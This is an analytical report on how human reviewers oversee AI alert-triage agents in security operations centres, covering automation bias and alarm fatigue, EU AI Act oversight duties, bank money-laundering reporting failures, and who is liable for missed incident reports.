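In the earlier SOC example, the AI closes about 2,700 alerts a day. The analysts in Bono's trial who saw the agent's verdicts took about 50 seconds per email. At that pace, reviewing every closure would take 37 hours a day, or the full shifts of nearly five people, and most alerts take longer to check than an email. An organisation that bought an AI to save this labour will not hire people to redo it, so it will either review a sample or expect analysts to approve closures at a glance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

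Real incidents are also far rarer among those closures, at about one in 18,000, than targets were in Wolfe's experiment, where people missed 30% of targets when one image in 100 contained one. Nobody has measured human performance at the lower rate, and reading log entries differs from searching pictures, so the figures don't transfer directly. But if analysts deferred to the AI as often as they did in Bono's trial, a daily recheck of 27 closures would find a real incident about every 1,235 days instead of every 667.

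Reviewers may miss the AI's mistakes because their attention drifts rather than because they are lazy. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute the misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering. Analysts told to concentrate will still struggle to do so through thousands of harmless alerts.

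A closed alert also comes with a written argument for closing it. Bono gives a real example for a harmless email, in which the agent notes that the sender is new and the domain's reputation unknown, then explains that these facts don't matter when everything else looks legitimate. Reading this rationale gives an analyst a reason not to investigate the unknown domain, which they might otherwise have investigated if they had noticed it independently.

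There is little evidence that fluent text itself worsens automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI in medicine, calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Bono's trial doesn't settle the question either, because no group saw the verdict without a rationale. A trial could settle it by comparing a group given only the label "not malicious" with a group given the same label and a paragraph of reasoning.

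Reviewers seldom learn that they have missed an attack. An analyst who escalates a harmless alert will probably hear about it from a senior colleague the same day, but one who approves closing an alert about a real attack hears nothing unless the attack is discovered some other way. Until then, the closure looks like a correct decision. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for a team of triage agents, cites an IBM figure of 241 days for organisations to identify and contain a breach. By then the analyst may have forgotten the alert or changed jobs.

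### When people ignore correct alerts

Analysts also dismiss correct warnings, especially after many false ones, which researchers call alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine, so those with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them.

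In the SOC example, an analyst has to check about 106 of the AI's flags to find one incident, which takes nearly 18 hours at ten minutes per flag. Closing any one flag after a quick look is reasonable because it would be right more than 99% of the time, but an analyst who did this for every flag would miss the real incidents.

The standard example is the retailer Target, whose security software warned of malware on its network in 2013. The company did not act in time, and thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. The outcome would have been no worse if an AI had closed those alerts. *CORTEX* cites the case as an example of real warnings being missed among false or unimportant ones.

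The field study by Banstola and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell alarm fatigue from good judgement. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign were raised because a device had connected to a default address of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts were probably right to close most of these, because they knew, as the agent did not, that students at the university routinely set up such tunnels. But an intruder can use the same service to reach a compromised machine, and analysts who have repeatedly closed these alerts will look less carefully at the next one.

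Analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them. They may have had good reason each time, but anyone who later reads only the filed report to find out why the SOC closed an alert will see a confident conclusion and won't know that the agent had expressed uncertainty.

Reducing false alarms would relieve alarm fatigue. But if a SOC does this by having the AI close more alerts, it relies on its analysts to notice when the AI closes an alert about a real incident, and analysts do this poorly.

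### Which remedies help reviewers

One proposal is to have analysts reach their own verdict before they see the AI's. Bono's control group supports this indirectly, since analysts who never saw the wrong verdict missed 17% of the planted cases, compared with 46% for those who did. More direct evidence comes from a study outside security, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people made decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Designs that forced people to think before accepting its suggestion, including one in which they had to decide first, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people liked these designs less.

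Reaching a verdict before seeing the AI's takes analysts as much work as triage without AI, so a security operations center could require it for a sample of closed alerts but not for all of them. The analyst's first verdict also has to stay on record, or analysts may change their answer once they see that the AI disagrees.

Planted test cases are meant to keep reviewers alert by making realistic attacks less rare, but results from other kinds of screening are mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. This also produced more false alarms. In breast screening,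 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over double screening.

These results suggest that scattering a few fake attacks among the closed alerts will probably not be enough. A SOC might do better by starting each review session with a batch of real past attacks and giving immediate feedback. The extra false alarms would be tolerable, since wrongly reopening a closed alert takes only a few minutes. Nobody appears to have tried this with analysts reviewing an AI's verdicts. Even if planted cases didn't improve reviewers' performance, the SOC could use them to measure it, as Bono's trial did.

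Recent evidence suggests that better explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. People overlooked small but important errors when they reviewed the usual long list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

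Evidence that an analyst can inspect may work better than an explanation. In the field study, analysts hardly used the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They then kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of tickets, and by the last four weeks they were using the agent for nearly half of the SOC's tickets. A screenshot proves that the agent did not invent a result, but it cannot reveal a search that the agent should have made and didn't. For example, an agent that checked only a malicious server's IP address could attach a genuine screenshot of a clean result.

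Training can also fail to reduce some errors. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, on the same kind of simulated flight. Students who were taught about both types of automation error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But the training had no effect on omission errors. A second crew member and an on-screen prompt to verify the aid's instructions reduced neither type of error.

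A likely reason is that an instruction from the aid gives people something specific to check, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid is silent. Even someone who has learned to distrust the aid must still decide which of the many periods when it is silent to investigate.

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Long experience gives partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. SOCs traditionally give triage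 to their most junior staff, who lack that experience.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, defined in the Act as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

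The experiments suggest that making reviewers aware of automation bias helps only partly. In Skitka's second study, students who knew about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events when the aid gave no alert. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes. For remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces, it does require in most cases that at least two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks may work better than Skitka's pairs, who shared one screen, but the rule guards only against acting on a false match, not against overlooking a true one.

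These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

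Most SOC triage agents will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. Annex III covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply, but the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, such as software that protects a power company's network. A tool that monitors employees for signs of insider theft is harder to classify, because Annex III also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

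## What banks' automated reporting failures show

Banks used software to select transactions for reporting long before security teams used AI for triage, and courts have examined some of the resulting failures in detail. In three large cases, against Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Westpac and TD Bank, most of the payments at issue never reached the part of the system that would have assessed or reported them. These payments generated no alerts, so a review of closed alerts would not have found them.

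### How banks monitor transactions

Governments require banks to help detect money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. Banks send reports to a financial intelligence agency, which is AUSTRAC in Australia and FinCEN in the United States.

Banks file some reports only when activity looks suspicious. The US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as part of its guilty plea, describes the usual process. Software checks transactions against rules, called scenarios, and raises an alert when one or more transactions match. A scenario might look for repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Analysts then review each alert and decide whether to investigate further or file a suspicious activity report.

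Commonwealth Bank processed more than 16 million transactions a day in 2018. From 2012 through 2017, its staff handled about 234,000 alerts, or roughly 107 a day, and filed more than 44,000 suspicious matter reports. That is about one report for every five alerts, far above the 0.01% base rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one security operations centre. However, a report requires only a suspicion and does not establish a crime. An Australian bank has three business days to report once it forms a suspicion, so the deadline does not start if no alert appears and nobody notices anything odd. The GDPR's reporting deadline similarly depends on awareness.

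Banks must file other reports even when they suspect nothing. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more within 10 business days, and US banks must report those above $10,000 within 15 days. Australian banks must also report every international transfer instruction they send or receive. Software can select and file these reports without an analyst.

### Commonwealth Bank's missing transaction code

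In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank began installing machines that counted cash deposits and credited them to an account immediately. Its reporting software searched for the two transaction codes that the machines used for cash and generated a report for each deposit of A$10,000 or more. This process worked when the bank tested it at launch.

In June, staff found that some deposits caused an error message on the bank's customer website. The bank fixed this in November by giving certain cash deposits a third code, 5000, but nobody added it to the reporting search. The agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) show that deposits with that code generated no threshold reports for almost three years, until September 1, 2015.

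The bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time, covering deposits of A$624.7 million. These accounted for about 95% of the reportable deposits made through the machines but only 2.3% of all the threshold reports the bank owed for the period, so a manager watching total filings would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

AUSTRAC noticed the problem by comparing two kinds of report. On August 7, 2015, the bank filed a suspicious matter report that mentioned two large cash deposits. AUSTRAC could not find the matching threshold reports and asked about them four days later. The bank then traced the fault and filed the outstanding reports by September 24. Of the late reports, 1,656 concerned transactions or accounts connected with money-laundering syndicates under police investigation.

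A second fault affected the alerts. In October 2012, the bank merged data from two systems and left blank the field that showed whether an account was personal or commercial. Monitoring rules relied on that field, so they did not work as intended on 778,370 accounts. Bank staff found the error in June 2014 but did not restore monitoring on every account until October 2015. Nobody can establish how many transactions went unmonitored, although the bank could later count the missing threshold reports.

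Commonwealth Bank paid a penalty of A$700 million, about 7% of its profit for 2017. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment against the bank (2018), the two sides assigned A$125 million of that to the 53,506 threshold reports, or about A$2,300 each, and A$100 million to the monitoring gap.

They assigned another A$125 million to only 149 reports of suspicious activity that the bank had filed late or not at all, or about A$840,000 each. In 138 of these cases, people were at fault because the bank had misunderstood the law. For example, its policy was not to report suspicious activity on an account if it had reported a similar pattern there in the previous three months.

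### Westpac's reports that never started

Several foreign banks used Westpac to pay people in Australia, and sent it files that each contained many payment instructions. Westpac's reporting system could not read these files directly, so it needed a separate converter for each foreign bank.

Westpac introduced the converters in stages in 2011. Staff wrongly came to believe that reporting had begun for two banks, which AUSTRAC's *Statement of agreed facts and admissions* (2020) calls Bank A and Bank B. Bank A had apparently fallen outside the August stage of the project. Between August 2011 and August 2012, about fifteen members of the technical team left to work for a rival, and nobody checked properly that reports for both banks were reaching AUSTRAC.

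From November 2013 to September 2018, Bank A sent Westpac 19,378,512 instructions, and Westpac reported none of them on time. They account for more than 99% of the 19,502,841 late reports in the case. The rest had various causes. In November 2018, for instance, support staff dealt with a technical fault by marking payments "complete" by hand, which stopped an automated step from passing 828 of them to the reporting system. Separately, one client's payments became reportable after another company took it over, but nobody at Westpac reviewed the bank's reporting duties in response.

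Westpac had several chances to find the main failure. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment against Westpac (2020), AUSTRAC recommended a review of unreported instructions in July 2013, but the resulting report in June 2014 missed the problem. Employees noticed in May 2017 that Westpac was not reporting Bank B's instructions, and in August one employee noticed the same about Bank A. The executive in charge of money-laundering reports did not learn of either until May 2018. Westpac told AUSTRAC on August 15, 2018, a year after the employee noticed the Bank A failure.

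Westpac knew about Bank A in August 2017 if a company knows whatever its employees know, or in May 2018 if only senior people's knowledge counts. The court did not have to choose between these dates because the deadline for each report ran from the day Westpac received the instruction.

Westpac paid a A$1.3 billion penalty for the late reports and other failures, including poor monitoring of 262 customers whose accounts showed signs of payments for child exploitation material. According to Westpac (2020), the chief executive stepped down, the chairman retired early and 38 people lost pay worth about A$20 million in total. That is about 1.5% of the penalty, which the company paid and its shareholders therefore bore. Westpac's own investigation found that some staff did not know where their responsibilities began or ended.

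The number of late reports overstates how much crime they might have revealed. Westpac described most of the payments as small, regular transfers from foreign government pension funds and companies. After consultants reviewed the unreported transfers, Westpac filed four reports of suspicious activity. However, more than 5.7 million of the late reports covered transactions that were by then too old for the tax office to correct the taxpayers' returns.

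### TD Bank's decision not to monitor

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, knew that it was leaving most transactions unmonitored. Its software excluded all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network for routine electronic payments between US bank accounts), most cheques and many other types of transaction. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, 92% of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and 2022, while executives enforced a policy of keeping budgets flat.

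Regulators, consultants and the bank's own auditors had raised concerns about its monitoring. In 2013, two US agencies fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to promptly report about $900 million in suspicious activity, despite numerous alerts. In 2018, a regulator criticised delays in its monitoring technology, and internal auditors found that scenarios for high-risk countries used an outdated list.

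Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them used accounts belonging to at least five shell companies. It had moved nearly $120 million before the bank filed its first suspicious activity report on the group, following a warning from law enforcement.

Some of the reports the bank did file left out the most useful fact, which was who had deposited the cash. Da Ying Sze, who laundered more than $470 million through the bank, brought large amounts of cash into branches and deposited it in other people's accounts. The bank reported these deposits, but more than 500 of the reports did not identify him as the depositor. Checking only whether a report existed would not have revealed the omission.

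Branch staff could have been a second source of warnings. But TD Bank told branches to stop filing internal reports about certain suspicious customers, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other charges. It agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to four US authorities, including $1.8 billion to the Justice Department (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). It also accepted an outside monitor and a $434 billion cap on the assets of its US banks. For a bank that had been saving money on compliance, a limit on growth may be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

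### Why a better model would not have found these payments

All three cases involved faults of coverage or configuration. If *c* is the share of reportable activity that a system covers, and *r* is its recall on the activity it covers, then

overall recall = *c* × *r*

If laundering at TD Bank had been spread evenly across its transactions, and monitoring had caught 90% of the laundering in the 8% of transactions it covered, overall recall would have been about 7% (0.08 × 0.9). A perfect model with the same coverage would have raised recall only to 8%, while a model that caught 70% but covered half of the transactions would have reached 35%. Laundering is not spread evenly, so these figures only illustrate how coverage limits recall.

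A SOC makes the same mistake if it tests its triage agent only on alerts the agent receives, because those tests won't reveal a server whose logs never arrive. Testing only at launch would also miss later failures like the one at Commonwealth Bank, where reporting worked until someone changed a transaction code for an unrelated reason.

Banks can detect many of these faults by comparing the number of reportable transactions with the number of reports filed, a check called reconciliation. Westpac had no such check on Bank A's instructions. When it ran monthly reconciliations on a small overseas payment service, one revealed missing reports in July 2019. But reconciliation would not have helped TD Bank, whose executives already knew about the gap.

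Newer technology can fail for similar reasons. In July 2025 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, warned that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its anti-money-laundering database involved improper use of compliance technology. Compliance technology includes more than machine learning, so the figure does not show how often machine-learning models fail.

### When banks report too much

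Raising penalties is an obvious response to missed reports, especially when outsiders rarely expose them, but high penalties can make the reports less useful.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2006) models a bank that monitors transactions and a government agency that uses the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report money laundering. When fines are too high, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions it considers less suspicious, which makes it harder for the agency to tell which reports matter.

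A simplified version shows the effect. Let *p* be the chance that a transaction is laundering, *F* the fine that the bank expects for not reporting a laundering transaction, and *k* the cost of filing a report. The bank files when the expected fine exceeds the cost:

*p* × *F* > *k*, or *p* > *k*/*F*

Suppose that a report costs $100 and that the bank has three groups of unusual transactions:

- 100 with a 50% chance of being laundering, so about 50 real cases
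- 1,000 with a 5% chance, so another 50
- 10,000 with a 0.2% chance, so another 20

The agency can investigate 100 reports and cannot tell the groups apart.

| Expected fine | Bank reports if the chance exceeds | Reports filed | Real cases reported (of 120) | Real cases among 100 investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $5,000 | 2% | 1,100 | 100 | About 9 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 120 | About 1 |

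With the highest fine, the bank misses nothing, but the agency catches almost nobody. Nearly all the reports it receives are false alarms, like the alerts that some security operations center (SOC) analysts have to review.

AI could produce the same result even if fines stayed the same. If it cut the cost of preparing a report from $100 to $1, a bank facing the lowest fine would also report every transaction with more than a 0.1% chance of being laundering, and file all 11,100 reports. An organisation that uses a language model to draft breach notifications has a similar incentive to over-report.

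The result depends on the agency being unable to rank reports. If the bank stated its suspicions honestly and precisely, or the agency had good software for sorting reports, investigators could start with the 100 strongest. Weak reports may also become useful later, when police search them for a name.

Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks does not always produce worthless reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' filings before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened in some way, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This does not refute Takáts, whose argument concerns excessive fines. An inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas fining a bank only for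 missed cases gives it no reason to hold back weak reports.

US authorities have tried to discourage defensive filing. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators told banks that a transaction near the $10,000 limit does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. They also said banks need not document a decision not to file. Skipping this documentation saves work, but it may leave an investigator with no explanation of why a bank closed an alert. The GDPR, by contrast, requires organizations to keep a record of data breaches they do not report.

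### Where the comparison with security incidents breaks down

Most of the missing reports in the Australian cases were required by clear-cut rules, such as the one covering cash deposits of A$10,000 or more, so the banks could calculate exactly how many they should have filed. A security operations center (SOC) has no such total to check its reports against. The monitoring gap on Commonwealth Bank's 778,370 accounts is a closer parallel, because the number of reports missed there remains unknown.

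Banks also face routine supervision. AUSTRAC receives millions of reports from a large bank each year and could notice that two were missing. An authority that receives an occasional breach notification from a company has much less to compare it with. The Australian banks could file the missing reports late because they still had the transaction records, while a company that discovers an old intrusion may have already deleted the logs.

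These cases may also make faults of judgement look rarer than they are. A regulator can prove that a bank omitted a transaction code or excluded all cheques from monitoring. It is much harder to prove that an analyst or a model should have found a particular payment suspicious, so such mistakes are less likely to reach court. The three banks' failures are good evidence that coverage faults can last for years and affect millions of transactions, but they cannot show how often automated systems examine a suspicious transaction and wrongly dismiss it.

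## Who is liable for a missed report, and where accountability gaps remain

Westpac bore nearly all of the cost of its late reports, with very little falling on the staff it penalised. Laws on security incidents similarly place the reporting duty on the company. A director, security chief, analyst, AI vendor or insurer bears part of the cost only in narrower circumstances.

### The company

An organisation can hire others to monitor its network and file its reports, but it usually keeps the legal duty to report. Article 23 of the EU's NIS2 requires the affected organisation itself to report an incident. DORA, the EU law for financial firms, lets a bank outsource its incident reporting but keeps the bank fully responsible for it. CIRCIA also allows a third party to submit a report without relieving the organisation of its duty. Without such rules, a company could escape the duty by hiring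 a contractor that could not afford a fine. An AI system could not take over the duty because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

In the closest precedent, a human contractor did the work that an AI system would do. R.R. Donnelley & Sons, a US printing and marketing company, paid a security firm to do the first review of its alerts. After an intruder entered Donnelley's network in late 2021, the firm escalated three alerts and reviewed at least 20 related ones without escalating them. Donnelley began to respond seriously only after another business with access to its network noticed odd activity. The intruder copied data belonging to 29 clients.

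R.R. Donnelley agreed in June 2024 to pay about $2.1 million to settle SEC charges. The SEC faulted the company for giving its contractor poor instructions on which alerts to escalate and for not checking the contractor's work. A company that lets an AI close alerts could easily make both mistakes. But because the case settled, no court has tested the SEC's reasoning, and two of the five commissioners objected to part of its legal basis.

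Maximum penalties vary widely between the general laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR, sets the same maximum penalty for failing to notify as for failing to keep data secure. The last column of the table applies each law to the example company, which has $2 billion in revenue. As a large managed service provider, the company would count as "essential", the higher of NIS2's two categories.

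| Law | Penalty for a missed or late report | Example company |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $40 million |
| NIS2 | National law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential organisations, and €7 million or 1.4% for others, whichever is higher | Up to $40 million or more, but not on top of a GDPR fine for the same conduct |
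| SEC rule | No fixed sum; the SEC negotiates a settlement or sues | Uncertain; R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million |
| CIRCIA, once in force | No fine for the missed report itself; CISA can demand information, then issue a subpoena that a court can enforce | A subpoena, and punishment for contempt if the company defies the court |

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that authorities can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement, although they need not show that its managers knew about it. The company's defence would therefore depend on much the same evidence it would use to show reasonable diligence under HIPAA, such as how carefully it chose and tested its AI.

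The date the company became aware of the theft affects whether the report was late, but may matter less to the size of the fine. Suppose the company notifies the authority on day 26. If it became aware on day 24, the report is on time, but the authority can still fine it up to the same 2% for poor detection. If it became aware on day 1, it has breached both duties. But for linked processing operations, the GDPR caps the total fine at the maximum for the most serious infringement, which is again 2%.

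Fines for late reports have been far below these limits. The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a breach 22 days late, close to the 20 days in the example. Ireland's authority fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was responsible for European users' data, had learned of a breach late because staff at its US parent did not follow the agreed procedure for passing it on. The authority held that the subsidiary had to make sure the procedure worked. Spain's authority fined Air Europa a combined €600,000 in 2021 for poor security and for violating Article 33, according to iiab.live's *GDPR fines and notices*.

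In the earlier calculation, looking for incidents became cheaper than not looking only when the penalty exceeded $1.5 million, and all of these fines are below that amount. A company that has already missed a deadline still has a reason to file late rather than stay silent, because GDPR authorities consider how they learned of an infringement, and under NIS2 the act of notifying "shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability".

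People can also sue under the GDPR for compensation for harm that an infringement caused, and the company has to prove that its security was appropriate. Compensation for the missing report itself is much harder to win. If a criminal used a copied record to trick a hospital employee on day 15, the employee would have to show that the company should have known of the theft earlier, that the hospital would then have warned its staff, and that the warning would have prevented the fraud. Another hospital supplier, which the same intruder attacked on day 10, would have almost no prospect of a claim, even though early warnings are partly meant to protect such companies.

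### Directors and the security chief

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, is the best-known executive convicted by a jury over an undisclosed breach. The Ninth Circuit's opinion on his appeal, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), describes what happened. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber's data security after a 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified in that investigation. In October 2016, hackers got in by nearly the same route and downloaded the names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people.

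Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewarded people for reporting security flaws, and omitted that the hackers had downloaded data. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had taken nothing.

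The jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony one knows someone else committed. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. Sullivan's last appeal ended on June 29, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court denied his petition (*Order List*, 2026).

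Both crimes require more than a missed report. For obstruction, prosecutors had to prove that Sullivan knew of the investigation and corruptly tried to impede it. For misprision, they had to prove "full knowledge" that the hackers had committed a felony. In the example, the security chief had no such knowledge on day 1, and a finding that a better-run SOC would have caught the theft would not prove that knowledge. Even the Justice Department accepted that obstruction requires a link between a person's conduct and an official proceeding, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026).

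The danger begins on day 24, when the chief learns of the theft. If a regulator were already investigating the company, a chief who relabelled the theft as an authorised test, or deleted the AI agent's log before lawyers could see it, would be acting much as Sullivan did. It might not help the chief that the reporting duty belonged to the company. Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not need to decide whether that mattered, because it was certain that the jury had also found him guilty of wilfully causing Uber to break its own duty.

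The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a US software company, involved something closer to an unintentional miss. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's network management software and used it to enter customers' systems. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It claimed, among other things, that staff had misclassified early incidents connected with the attack and so never reported them to management.

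A federal judge rejected that claim in July 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains that the company's incident response plan was relevant to its disclosure controls, the procedures that get important information to the people who decide what to publish. But isolated errors in applying the plan did not make those controls deficient. By the same reasoning, one wrong classification by an AI system would not show that a company had broken securities law.

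An AI's errors are less clearly isolated. An analyst who misjudges one alert may judge the next correctly, but an agent that closes alerts whenever its searches return nothing will keep doing so until someone changes it. The SEC could argue that this is a fault in the procedure itself. The ruling also came from a single trial judge, so other courts need not follow it.

The fraud claims that survived concerned a security statement on SolarWinds' website, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*. A company would be taking a similar risk if it told customers that its analysts review every alert while its AI closed 2,700 a day that nobody read. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described the decision as an exercise of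 its discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

While the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer was pending, security chiefs feared that the agency would use their own frank risk assessments against them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The same fear could discourage them from measuring how many attacks an AI system misses, since a record of a 5% miss rate might later appear in court. The dismissal reduces that fear but does not remove it. Not measuring the rate avoids creating that record but makes it harder to show that the company was diligent.

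EU law goes further in making managers responsible. Article 20 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires a company's management body to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures. National law must allow members of that body to be held liable if the company breaks Article 21, which covers security measures, including incident handling. Article 23 covers reporting, so Article 20 does not directly make a director liable for a late report. It would apply if the report was late because the board had approved a SOC in which nobody checked the alerts the AI closed.

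According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a broader rule requires EU countries to be able to hold personally liable anyone with authority to represent the organisation, take decisions for it or control it. Authorities can also have the chief executive of an essential organisation temporarily suspended if the organisation does not comply with enforcement measures. The authority would first have to order the company to fix the problem, so a single missed report would not lead straight to suspension. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the form of managers' liability depends on national law, so a director may face a personal fine in one EU country but only a claim from the company in another.

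In the United States, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors made no real attempt to oversee a serious risk or ignored clear warnings. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed such a suit against SolarWinds' directors because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. A board that received yearly figures on the incidents its AI missed and asked about them would be fairly safe, even if the AI then missed a costly theft.

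### The analyst

Reporting laws place no duty on the analyst who approves closing an alert. An analyst who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to face a regulator or a court, but may well face a disciplinary hearing. In the example, no analyst looked at the login on day 1, so the company could blame an analyst only if its rules had assigned someone to review the alerts the AI closed.

Many SOCs could easily write such a rule, but an analyst who had to review 2,700 closures a day would approve nearly all of them without reading them. If a theft was later discovered, the record would still list the analyst as having approved the decision.

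### The AI vendor

A company that has paid for an investigation and perhaps a fine will want to recover the money from the firm that sold it the AI, but the contract usually makes this difficult. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year, exclude lost profits, and state that the product may not detect every threat.

Suppose the company pays its vendor $120,000 a year, about what it would cost to run AIDA on 3,000 alerts a day. If the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, the company could recover at most 4% of the $3 million it spent on the theft, and nothing for losing the hospital group that provides a fifth of its revenue.

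Courts do not always enforce these caps. Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty software update that disrupted thousands of its flights in July 2024, and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often do not cover. A single wrong verdict by an AI agent would rarely amount to gross negligence, but the vendor would be in a weaker position if it knew the agent treated failed searches as proof of safety and sold it without a warning.

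Even without a cap, the company would have to prove that the vendor broke its contract, and a wrong verdict from the system does not prove that. If the vendor had promised 95% recall and delivered it, the SOC in the earlier example would still have about 55 misses a year. To show that recall was lower than promised, the company would need to know how many real incidents it had missed, which is hard for a working SOC to find out.

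The company would have a stronger case if it could show that the agent malfunctioned on this alert. It would need the agent's search records, the instructions and settings in use that day, and the exact model version. The vendor may hold some of these and may have replaced the model since. The vendor could also argue that the company chose the threshold or failed to collect the relevant log, and the company would need its own records to respond.

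New EU rules make some claims against software makers easier, but probably not this one. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. An agent the company had used since 2025 would normally remain under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software.

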